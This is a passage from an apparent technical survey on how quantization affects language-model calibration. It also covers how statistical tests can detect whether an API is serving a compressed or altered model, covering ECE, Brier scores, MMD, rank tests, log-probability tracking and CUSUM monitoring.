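The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. For example, two models could each get 80 of 100 two-option questions right. One gives every answer 80% confidence. The other gives 60 answers 100% confidence, all of them right, and the remaining 40 answers 50% confidence, with 20 right. Both have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.20.

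### Answers can change while ECE stays at zero

Suppose the reference model answers 100 two-option questions, each with 70% confidence, and gets 70 right. Its ECE is zero. The compressed model also has 70% confidence in each answer, but it gets ten of those 70 questions wrong and ten of the other 30 right. It still scores 70 out of 100, so its ECE is also zero. The Brier score is 0.42 for both models, although one answer in five has changed. Total variation would reveal the change, because it is 0.4 on each of the 20 changed questions and averages 0.08 over the whole set.

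ECE can also jump when no answer changes. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probabilities for two options go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.95 and 0.05. The top answer stays the same, but if the model is right on half of such questions, its ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.45. (The "calibration data" in the title is text used to fit the quantizer and is unrelated to ECE.)

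### Quantization usually worsens calibration, but not reliably

Early evidence suggested that calibration error might be a good warning sign. In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to quantize models from four families, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, to 4 bits and tested them on six commonsense tasks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short text, the four models with about seven billion weights all gave less probability to the true answer after quantization. The drop ranged from 0.6 points for OPT to 3.1 points for LLaMA, and all four drops were statistically significant. Calibration error rose in most tests, by up to 4.1 points, but for the smallest OPT model it fell by 3.5 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. Confidence shifted most on questions where the original model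 was already unsure, as expected from the role of small margins in the previous section.

Later results are more mixed. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested five models at 8 and 4 bits on five datasets. Calibration error stayed the same or rose for two Qwen models and tended to fall for Mistral-7B. For Llama-2-7B, it fell at 8 bits and showed no clear pattern at 4. They judged the effect minor overall. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ECE rose from 0.15 to 0.26 when a different 4-bit method was used to compress Mistral-7B for a medical task.

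Yang, Hou and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, with eight models of up to eight billion weights and nine datasets. For each of six ways of making a 4-bit copy, they counted how many of the 72 combinations of model and dataset scored worse than the original:

| Measure | Share of combinations that got worse |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76–85% |
| Brier score | 78–86% |
| ECE | 58–67% |

The quantized model's ECE was no worse than the original's in at least a third of the combinations. If quantization had no effect, ECE would get worse in about half of them by chance, so it is a weak signal. Accuracy and the Brier score were much more consistent.

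The damage to a model's confidence also depends on the fitting text. One of the nine tasks asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On average, copies fitted with Wikipedia text agreed with the original on 74% of these decisions. Agreement rose to 85% when three-quarters of the fitting text came from questions where the original gave its leading answers similar probabilities. This mix was not the best for ordinary multiple-choice questions, so Yang, Hou and colleagues advise choosing the text to suit the model's intended use.

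### ECE fell in three of four 4-bit decision models

Blagojevich and Sunderland calculated ECE and Brier scores for the two decision models described earlier, using all 31,275 questions:

| Model | Copy | Answers changed | Accuracy change (points) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 16-bit original | – | – | 0.0355 | 0.2638 |
| 9B | 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.6% | 0.00 | 0.0358 | 0.2643 |
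| 9B | 8-bit (FP8) | 1.2% | −0.20 | 0.0370 | 0.2658 |
| 9B | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 3.5% | −0.36 | 0.0343 | 0.2684 |
| 9B | 4-bit (NVFP4) | 4.6% | −0.95 | 0.0366 | 0.2747 |
| 27B | 16-bit original | – | – | 0.0252 | 0.2344 |
| 27B | 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.8% | −0.07 | 0.0255 | 0.2347 |
| 27B | 8-bit (FP8) | 1.7% | −0.11 | 0.0261 | 0.2353 |
| 27B | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 3.2% | −0.02 | 0.0226 | 0.2372 |
| 27B | 4-bit (NVFP4) | 4.8% | −0.65 | 0.0235 | 0.2443 |

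Three of the four 4-bit copies had a lower ECE than their original, while all four 8-bit copies had a slightly higher one. Flagging every increase in ECE would therefore catch all the 8-bit copies but miss most of the 4-bit copies, which are more heavily compressed.

Before they had any results, Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted that calibration would worsen before accuracy did. They scored this prediction on the 9B model, and it failed. For instance, that model's Q4_K_M copy lost 0.36 points of accuracy while its ECE improved.

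Compression would produce this pattern if it slightly lowered the confidence of an overconfident model. The model's confidence would move closer to its accuracy, and ECE would fall even though many answers had changed. Blagojevich and Sunderland do not report average confidence, so this explanation is only a guess.

The Brier score did much better, rising in both models in step with the number of changed answers, from the mildest copy to the most heavily altered one. But the increases were small. The 27B model's Q8_0 copy scored 0.0003 worse than the original, and running the uncompressed 9B model in another engine changed the score by as much.

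### Sometimes ECE only repeats the loss of accuracy

A large rise in ECE is not always separate evidence of damage. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) simulated plain rounding on two small Qwen3 models and gave each 1,200 multiple-choice questions, with the options in several orders.

| Model | Precision | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16-bit | 0.494 | 0.676 | 0.182 |
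| 0.6B | 4-bit | 0.351 | 0.683 | 0.332 |
| 0.6B | 3-bit | 0.254 | 0.767 | 0.514 |
| 1.7B | 16-bit | 0.674 | 0.914 | 0.240 |
| 1.7B | 4-bit | 0.618 | 0.902 | 0.284 |
| 1.7B | 3-bit | 0.266 | 0.617 | 0.351 |

In every row, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, apart from rounding. This happens when a model is overconfident in every group, because the gaps then all have the same sign and taking absolute values makes no difference. At 4 bits, the smaller model's ECE rose by 0.150. Lost accuracy accounts for 0.143 of this and higher confidence for 0.007, so a checker who already knew the accuracy would have learned almost nothing from ECE.

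The 3-bit copy of the smaller model answered correctly about as often as random guessing among four options would, but its average confidence rose to 77%.

### Can the model still tell right from wrong?

Many applications use confidence to decide which answers to trust, so they need right answers to still get higher confidence than wrong ones after compression. ECE does not measure this, but the AUC from the first section can if it compares right and wrong answers instead of changed and unchanged models. It is then the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, 4-bit rounding lowered this AUC from 0.69 to 0.56 for the smaller model, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and from 0.78 to 0.75 for the larger.

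Compression might also affect some subjects more than others. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) compared 5-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama-3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions about the arts, geography, history and science. Ranking the subjects by AUC gave the same order at both precisions, with arts highest and science lowest. But the order changed completely between precisions when the subjects were ranked by M-ratio, which divides how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by a measure of how well the model performs on the questions. Arts ranked last at 5 bits, with an M-ratio of 0.61, and first at 16 bits, with 1.54.

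Cacioli concludes that quantization changes how subjects rank by M-ratio, and recommends using the AUC instead. The recommendation is sensible, but quantization may not have caused the change. Science ranked last, with an M-ratio of 0.79, in an earlier 5-bit measurement of the same model on different questions, and first, with 1.35, in the new 5-bit measurement. The M-ratio seems to change a lot even at the same precision, probably because the performance measure in its denominator was small, which made the ratio unstable. A stable ranking of four subjects in one model isn't strong evidence for the AUC, since two random rankings would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching.

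### A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero

Chance makes ECE too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with about 80% confidence, and the checker sorts the answers into ten equal groups. Each group should have 80 right answers out of 100, but the accuracy will vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.04$. On average it will miss its true value by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.032. ECE uses absolute values, so a group that is too high can't cancel one that is too low. The expected result is

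$$\text{ECE from chance} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,a(1-a)}{N}}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. It is about 0.03 in this example. With 200 questions it would be 0.07, and with 10,000 it would be 0.01. Two published ECE figures can therefore differ by 0.02 simply because one test was ten times longer.

Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, each time with 200 answers and 15 groups. ECE was consistently large, although the true calibration error was zero. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it hard to use ECE to show that a model is well calibrated.

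Using fewer groups reduces the chance error but makes it more likely that a group contains both overconfident and underconfident answers, which cancel and make ECE too low. The best number of groups grows with the number of questions. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper limits on the bias for equal-width and equal-count groups, and the number of groups that minimises that bias.

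Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that equal-count groups gave less biased results than equal-width ones. They also recommend two corrected versions of ECE. One estimates the chance error in each group and subtracts it, and the other adds groups as long as the more confident groups are also more accurate. *V-ECE* (2026) learns a correction to the model's confidence from some of the data and measures how much it improves predictions on the rest. A badly learned correction can only make this estimate too low, whereas ordinary ECE is biased upward.

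Chance matters less when two models answer the same questions, because they share most of their lucky and unlucky answers. For the 27B decision model and its Q4_K_M copy, the standard error of the accuracy difference was 0.09 percentage points, or 0.0009 (see the previous section). If the model is overconfident in every group, ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy, and its change has about the same standard error. ECE fell by 0.0026, nearly three times that standard error, so the fall is probably real. However, a lower ECE does not mean that the copy behaves like the original.

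### Testing for miscalibration and testing for a change

A simple test of calibration compares the number of right answers, $R$, with the number that the model's confidence implies. If $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, then

$$z = \frac{\sum_i c_i - R}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)}}$$

For a calibrated model, $z$ exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time. With accuracy around 80%, the test needs about 1,100 questions to detect overconfidence of 3 percentage points with 80% power, and about 9,900 questions to detect 1 point. It cannot detect errors that cancel, such as when a model is 10 points overconfident on half the questions and 10 points underconfident on the rest.

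*T-Cal* (2022) describes a formal test that can detect such cases. The test groups answers by the model's probabilities and multiplies the errors of different answers in the same group. If the model is calibrated, these errors are unrelated and their products average zero. If the model is overconfident in a group, the errors there tend to have the same sign, so their products are positive on average. Multiplying the errors of different answers also avoids the upward bias of ordinary ECE.

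However, both tests measure whether a model is calibrated, while detecting the effects of compression requires knowing whether calibration has changed. The smaller Qwen3 model was overconfident by 18 points before compression, so the original and every copy would fail.

To test for a change in ECE, the checker can adapt the random-splitting test from the first section by swapping the two models' results on a random half of the questions each time. If the models are overconfident throughout and their average confidence hardly changes, ECE changes by about as much as accuracy does, so this test needs about as many questions as the paired accuracy test and would give no earlier warning.

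### Temperature scaling fixes ECE and leaves the flips

A developer can fix a model's calibration without correcting its answers. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number, $T$, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of questions with known answers.

Suppose a compressed model answers two-option questions with 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, so its ECE is 0.10. Its two logits differ by ln 9, or 2.20 nats, whereas 80% confidence corresponds to a difference of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ of 2.20/1.39 = 1.58 lowers the confidence to 80% and the ECE to zero. This doesn't change the order of the logits, so any answer that flipped during compression remains flipped.

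Yang, Hou and colleagues fitted a temperature for each combination of model and dataset. Across six multiple-choice datasets, the ECE of one type of 4-bit copy averaged 0.015 above the original's before scaling and 0.050 below it afterwards. Scaling did not change the number of answers on which the copies agreed with their originals. The copies looked better calibrated than the originals, presumably because the originals had not been scaled.

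Better calibration can move a model further from its original. A second temperature method in the same study left agreement at 82.5% but increased the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.032 to 0.045. More flexible corrections, which can change the ranking of the options, raised accuracy from 68% to about 70% but cut agreement with the original to 77–78%. A low ECE may therefore mean only that someone has recalibrated the model.

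Pruning could do the reverse, changing ECE a lot but few answers. The experiments so far in this section all used quantization, but Khan and Tiwari's removal of eight layers suggests that pruning could have this effect, because it shrank margins to about a ninth of their size and changed few answers. On a two-option question, shrinking a margin from 4 nats to 0.44 would reduce confidence from 98% to 61%. If the original model had been right on 98% of such questions and the answers stayed the same, ECE would rise from zero to 0.37. Temperature scaling could undo nearly all of this, because a temperature of one-ninth would multiply the margins by nine and return them to about their original size.

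### Monitoring without known answers

ECE and the Brier score require questions with known answers, which are rarely available for the requests that users send to a deployed model. Mean confidence and entropy can be calculated for any request. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0.69 nats when it splits its probability equally between two. Neither confidence nor entropy depends on which option has which probability. If two options at 0.7 and 0.3 swap probabilities, the model's answer changes, but confidence is still 0.7 and entropy is still 0.61 nats.

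Mean confidence often fails to reveal serious damage. It rose by less than one point when the smaller Qwen3 model lost 14 points of accuracy at 4 bits. At 3 bits, accuracy was near chance in both models, but mean confidence had risen in one and fallen in the other. In the HellaSwag tests by Proskurina and colleagues, it stayed between 96% and 97% for all four models, although the probability of the true answer fell in each. Singh and Sajjad also found that it was mostly stable, with some exceptions. When Llama-2-7B judged whether comments were toxic, its confidence fell by 13% at 4 bits and its accuracy by 14%.

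Entropy can be more informative when compression is severe. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) measured it while Qwen3-4B generated text. A 3-bit copy running at a temperature of 0.6 had the same average entropy as the original at 0.74, and a 4-bit copy showed a smaller increase. Most of the increase came from tokens where entropy was already high. Adding random noise of the same size to the original's logits did not have this effect, so 3-bit quantization must have a more systematic effect than the noise described in the previous section.

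The 3-bit copy matched the original best at a higher temperature, even though lowering the temperature would have reduced its extra entropy. A lower temperature brought the copy closer to the original where both models had the same top token. Where the top token had flipped, only a higher temperature could give the original's choice more probability, and these rare flips accounted for most of the divergence. For a requested temperature of 0.6, Athmaram and colleagues therefore chose 1.01 and switched off a filter that excludes unlikely tokens. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 24% to 51%, largely because the model got stuck in endless repetition less often. Temperature can therefore have a large effect on answers that the software samples at random, although it does not change the top token. The best temperature also depends on the measure of distance, and KL divergence with the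 two models in reverse order favoured a lower one.

For multiple-choice questions, Khan and colleagues found that averaging each option's probability over four orders of the options gave a better signal than the confidence of a single answer. The 4-bit copy of the smaller model often picked the same letter with high confidence, whichever option stood next to it. Averaging exposed this because each order gave that letter to a different option. The smaller model's mean confidence after averaging fell from 58% to 39% at 4 bits, while its mean confidence without averaging barely changed. For the larger model, the averaged figure fell from 80% to 75%.

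The checker can also count how often the answer changes with the order. It changed for 42% of pairs of orders in the smaller original model and 64% in its 4-bit copy. For the larger model, the figures were 28% and 34%. Neither method needs known answers, but averaging takes four times as much computation. They also won't catch mild compression. In the smaller model's 8-bit copy, answers changed for 43% of pairs, compared with 42% in the original.

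Some systems answer only when confidence is above a threshold, and the operator can count how many questions they answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and used questions with known answers to set new thresholds for each precision. The error rate stayed below its 10% limit every time, but the share of questions answered was more sensitive to quantization. An operator who watched only the error rate could miss that the compressed model was declining more questions.

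Confidence is more useful for deciding which individual answers to check. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested a system that forwards a question when confidence falls below a threshold. It reached 99.5 to 99.7% agreement with the original model by forwarding 17 to 18% of the public questions. On their private business data, it had to forward 26 to 30%.

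## How often do tests for a changed model raise false alarms or miss?

A test that uses only an API's replies can keep false alarms close to a chosen rate, such as 5%, but will often miss a model compressed to 8 bits. Gao, Liang and Guestrin ran one such test on eight models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), and it missed the 8-bit copy between 0% and 94% of the time, depending on the model. Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive, but their main results come from a benchmark that includes no quantized models. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test that runs every hour raises hundreds of false alarms a year.

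### The two-sample problem

Sampled answers vary even when the model stays the same, so a user who sees only text has to compare collections of answers. The user can send a set of prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, or to the same API on two different dates, and then test whether one distribution could have produced both collections. Statisticians call this the two-sample problem.

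The permutation test from the first section compares the real difference between the two groups with the differences produced by randomly splitting the pooled answers. If the model hasn't changed, it doesn't matter which group an answer came from, so the real split is one of many equally likely splits. Its difference will be among the most extreme 5% about 5% of the time. The test works for any statistic and doesn't require knowing the distribution of answers.

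Suppose a user asks each model the same question four times. The reference model answers A three times and B once, and the API answers B every time, so the shares of A differ by 0.75. There are 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four, and 10 of them put all three As in the same group, so the p-value is 10/70, or 0.14, which is weak evidence. With eight answers from each model and the same shares, the p-value would be 90/12,870, or 0.007.

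The guarantee depends on the answers being independent. If the provider stores an answer and returns it ten times, the test counts that one answer as ten pieces of evidence. A permutation test also can't distinguish compression from a new GPU or a different temperature, since all three can change the distribution.

### Counting matching tokens

Gao and colleagues needed a statistic that works on whole passages, where two answers are almost never identical. They count the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. If the models are the same, an answer from the API should match the reference model's answers about as well as those match each other. The statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

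$$\mathrm{MMD} = \overline{k}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \overline{k}_{\text{API,API}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{ref,API}}$$

where each $\overline{k}$ is the average number of matches between answers from the two named sources. On average, this equals a sum of squared differences in how often each token $v$ appears at each position $i$:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sum_i \sum_v \left(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\right)^2$$

The statistic therefore ignores how tokens combine. If the reference model writes "red car" and "blue bus" equally often, and the API writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often, the MMD is zero even though the two models never give the same answer. Quantization is unlikely to produce such an exact swap.

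In the main experiment, models continued 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages, with answers of 50 tokens and an average of ten answers per prompt from each model. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. (A watermarked model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its text.) The median conceals large differences between models:

| Model | 4-bit copy missed | 8-bit copy missed | False alarms |
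|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 7% | 21% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0% | 92% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 70% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 1% | 64% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 88% | 94% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 37% | 76% | 6% |

The false-alarm rates are close to the intended 5%. For Gemma-2, the test flagged the 8-bit copy 6% of the time, as often as it flagged the unchanged model.

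These figures come from comparing tokens, but many APIs return plain text, so the user has to compare characters. For Llama-3 8B, comparing characters raised the miss rate from 7% to 62% for the 4-bit copy and from 21% to 70% for the 8-bit copy. Using fifty answers per prompt instead of ten lowered these rates to about 0% and 4%. Power also depends heavily on the prompts. In one set of tests, power against an 8-bit copy was 0.11 with English Wikipedia passages and 1.00 with French ones.

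Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. They set a stricter significance level of 1% and accepted an endpoint if it matched the original at either 32 or 16 bits. Both choices reduce false alarms and increase misses. The same audit never flagged their own 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, and it flagged their 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Ten of the 20 endpoints that passed served one of these two models, so passing is almost no evidence that they weren't running at 8 bits. Only two providers disclosed changes of this kind. One of them, Together.ai, had mentioned quantization and passed every test.

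The 11 failures are also hard to interpret. Perplexity failed every test, and its answers varied less than the original model's. A lower temperature could cause that, and the test can distinguish a temperature of 0.5 from 1.0 almost every time.

### Ranking each answer

Repeating a prompt ten times may reveal to the provider that someone is testing the model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API only once. But the user must be able to run the real model, so the test works only for models with public weights.

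For each prompt, the user's own copy generates 100 answers. It then scores those answers and the API's answer by how surprising their tokens are. A token scores the logarithm of its place in the reference model's ranking, so the top token scores 0 and the third scores 1.10, and the answer's score is the average. If the API's answer has score $s_i$ and the local answers have scores $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{im}$, its rank is

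$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j: s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i\,\#\{j: s_{ij} = s_i\}\right)$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API runs the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A compressed model that picks unlikely tokens slightly too often will produce too many high ranks. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

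$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of the $n$ ranks. Four evenly spaced ranks (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02, while ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38.

Zhu and colleagues assume that a provider might send only some requests to the compressed model, so they report power averaged over every possible share, from 0% to 100%. At the 5% significance level, a test that guessed at random would score 0.05. Their test scored 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models and 0.13 for an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2 3B. For the 8-bit copies of Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, it scored 0.049, no better than chance. MMD scored 0.043 and 0.090 on those two.

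They also compared each model with itself on a different GPU. The rank test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and MMD in 8% to 14%, although both were set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. Hardware noise may therefore push the real rate above the chosen one.

A formatting difference caused a much larger error. MMD flagged Mistral 7B on one provider's API in every trial because the API dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank test had flagged the same endpoint 19% of the time.

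### One token and its log-probabilities

An API that returns log-probabilities reveals much more per request. In their 2025 work, Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this and compare the averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average log-probabilities in the two groups, and $n$ is the number of tokens seen. If two tokens move from −0.40 to −0.46 and from −1.41 to −1.30, $S$ is 0.085. A permutation test shows whether that is more than the usual variation between requests. When a token is missing from one response's list, they give it the lowest value on that list.

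They compared three methods on a benchmark of their own, TinyChange, which contains 58 altered versions of each of five small models:

| Method | ROC AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

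Log-probability tracking is clearly far cheaper, but the intervals overlap too much to show that it detects more than the algebra questions do. The algebra test averages the absolute differences on individual questions, so gains on some questions can't cancel losses on others, as they can in an ordinary comparison of accuracy.

The TinyChange benchmark includes models changed by fine-tuning (further training), pruning and random noise added to the weights, but no quantized models. Many of the changes are tiny, such as one step of fine-tuning or removing one weight in 1,024. An AUC of 0.915 therefore doesn't show how often the method would catch an 8-bit copy. Quantization rounds the weights, which resembles adding random noise in some ways, so the method may well work on quantized models.

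Tests with the same AUC can have different miss rates, even at the same false alarm rate. If the statistic follows bell curves of equal width for changed and unchanged models, an AUC of 0.915 means that a test with 5% false alarms misses 38% of changes. A method that always caught 83% of changes and couldn't distinguish the other 17% from no change would have the same AUC, but would miss about 16% of changes at that false alarm rate.

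### Waiting for a tie to break

The border-input test needs only text and uses prompts where two tokens are tied, as the first section explained. A low temperature makes small changes easier to detect on these prompts. Suppose a change to the model gives one of the tied tokens a lead of 0.01 nats. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a user would need roughly half a million requests to each model to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the lead is effectively 10 nats and the probability is 99.995%. An ordinary prompt where the top token already led by 1 nat would not reveal this change at low temperature, because that token would appear every time both before and after the change.

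Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by sending each candidate three times and keeping those that produce more than one answer. In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in the old answers but not the new ones, or the reverse. When $k$ tokens are equally likely, with $n_1$ old answers and $n_2$ new ones,

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \leq k\left(q^{n_1} + q^{n_2}\right)$$

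where $q = 1 - 1/k$ is the chance that a single answer is not one particular token.

With two tied tokens, 50 old answers and three new ones, the limit on the false alarm rate is 25%, because three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Ten new answers would reduce it to 0.2%. The test almost never misses a change that breaks the tie, but it misses any change that leaves the tokens tied.

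Averaging the total variation over five prompts, with three new answers to each, gave an AUC of 0.90 on TinyChange at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. This version of TinyChange didn't include quantization either, so these results share the benchmark's limitation.

The method also depends on finding ties. With 2,000 candidate prompts, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

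### Why the studies disagree

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results for Model Equality Testing. The test's power against 8-bit copies of smaller models was always below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, the level of a useless test. It did better on 70-billion-weight models, but its power fell to about 0.05 when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy and the rest from the original model.

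This result differs from Gao and colleagues' median power of 77.4% mostly because the two studies tested different things. Their median includes 4-bit copies, watermarks and 70-billion-weight models, all of which are easier to detect. Power was 36% or lower for 8-bit copies of five of their six smaller models. The prompts could explain much of the remaining difference, since power varied a lot between English and French. The test scored low on TinyChange because many of the changes in it are much smaller than ordinary quantization.

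Cai and colleagues tried other methods, which did no better. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%. They also compared greedy answers from several APIs with those of a local copy on 100 prompts. None of the answers matched exactly, so a test that treated every mismatch as a change would have flagged every provider. Cai and colleagues warn that MMD can also be large between two honest deployments of the same model, because providers use different serving software.

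Later studies also found large differences between providers. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) describe IRIS, a test that asks a model for random numbers or strings and examines the biases in its replies. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, and they attribute this to real differences in quantization and kernels. *KBF* (2026) cites another comparison in which 10 of 34 such pairs differed more than different models do. Whether these are false alarms depends on what the user counts as an unchanged model.

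Changes to a model's settings can also trigger alarms. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. They test each question separately and combine the p-values so that one strong result can still produce a low combined value. For example, one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 combine to 0.005. With 250 requests, the test had high detection rates when one of 16 models replaced another, but for some models even minor changes to the settings triggered an alarm. The experiments replaced whole models, so they don't measure how often the test misses quantization.

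| Test | Access needed | Changes tested | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, in Gao and colleagues | Text | 4-bit and 8-bit copies, token by token | Set to 5%, measured at 4–7% | 0–88% at 4 bits, 0–94% at 8 bits |
| The same test, in Cai and colleagues | Text | 8-bit copies of smaller models | Set to 5% | Over 80%, usually about 95% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, and a local copy of the model | 4-bit and 8-bit copies, in every mixture | Set to 5%, measured at 6–9% on another GPU | No better than chance for two of three 8-bit copies |
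| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | Fine-tuning, pruning, noise | No single threshold | AUC of 0.915 |
| Border inputs | Text at very low temperature | Fine-tuning, pruning, noise | No single threshold | AUC of 0.90 |
| IRIS | Text | Another model answering 30% of requests | 1.7% | 15% on average |

The IRIS figures cover only pairs of models that an initial check had judged distinguishable.

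### Hiding a compressed model among genuine answers

Cai and colleagues' mixing experiment shows how easily a provider could hide a compressed model. If the provider sends a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to the compressed model, the probability of every answer moves only $\varepsilon$ times as far from the original as it would if all requests went there. The standard error of an estimated probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so the user needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as many requests to detect the change equally reliably, or 25 times as many when the share is 20%.

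A completely different model is easier to catch because it may give answers that the original never gives. If half of its answers are like this and it handles every request, a user has a 97% chance of seeing at least one within five requests. If it handles only 20% of requests, the user needs 29 requests for a 95% chance, which is about six times as many rather than 25 times as many. A compressed copy is rarely this easy to catch, because it mostly gives the same answers as the original with slightly different probabilities.

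*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit that checks individual requests using verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check how a server produced a result. At a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per request, the audit caught a quantized request at least 1.3% of the time and a request answered by a different model more than 40% of the time. Because false alarms are so rare, many of these weak checks can be combined. If requests are independent, checking 350 quantized requests would produce at least one alarm 99% of the time, while checking 350 honest requests would produce a false alarm at most 0.35% of the time.

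### What hourly testing costs

An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so at the 5% level it raises an average of 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. These alarms may come in clusters. If each test uses the last 24 hours of answers, consecutive tests share 23 hours of answers, and one unusual batch can set off several alarms in a row. Reusing one stored set of reference answers causes a similar problem, because an unrepresentative set affects every later test.

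The simplest remedy is a stricter significance level. To average one false alarm a year, the user would need a level of 1 in 8,760, or 0.011%. In the sample-size formula from the section on accuracy, $z_\alpha$ then rises from 1.645 to 3.69, and the number of answers needed for 80% power rises by a factor of

$$\frac{(3.69 + 0.84)^2}{(1.645 + 0.84)^2} \approx 3.3$$

This is affordable because the test costs cents a year. The user also needs more than 1,000 random splits in the permutation test to reliably estimate a p-value as small as 0.0001.

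### Adding up weak evidence

A strict threshold applied to each hour separately can miss a slight change in the model, because the statistic may be a little high for days without ever crossing the threshold. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up these small excesses. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for continuous inspection, and Chauvin and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement to log-probability tracking.

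Let $x_t$ be the statistic in hour $t$, measured in standard deviations above its normal average. The running total is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and an alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$, often 0.5, pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. If four hourly values are 1.2, 0.1, 1.8 and 0.9, the total goes from 0.7 to 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0. None of the four values is remarkable, but the total is climbing.

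The next table compares three rules when a change raises the statistic by one standard deviation, assuming hourly values are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Rule | False alarms per year | Average time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm above 1.645 standard deviations | 438 | 4 hours |
| Alarm above 3.69 standard deviations | 1 | 12 days |
| CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 7.2$ | 1 | 15 hours |

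The strict threshold would detect a sudden jump of five standard deviations about as fast as CUSUM, so CUSUM is most useful for small, lasting changes. But it also adds up harmless changes. If a busier server raises the statistic slightly on weekdays, the total will climb all week. The user therefore needs to measure the normal average and spread over a period that includes such variation.

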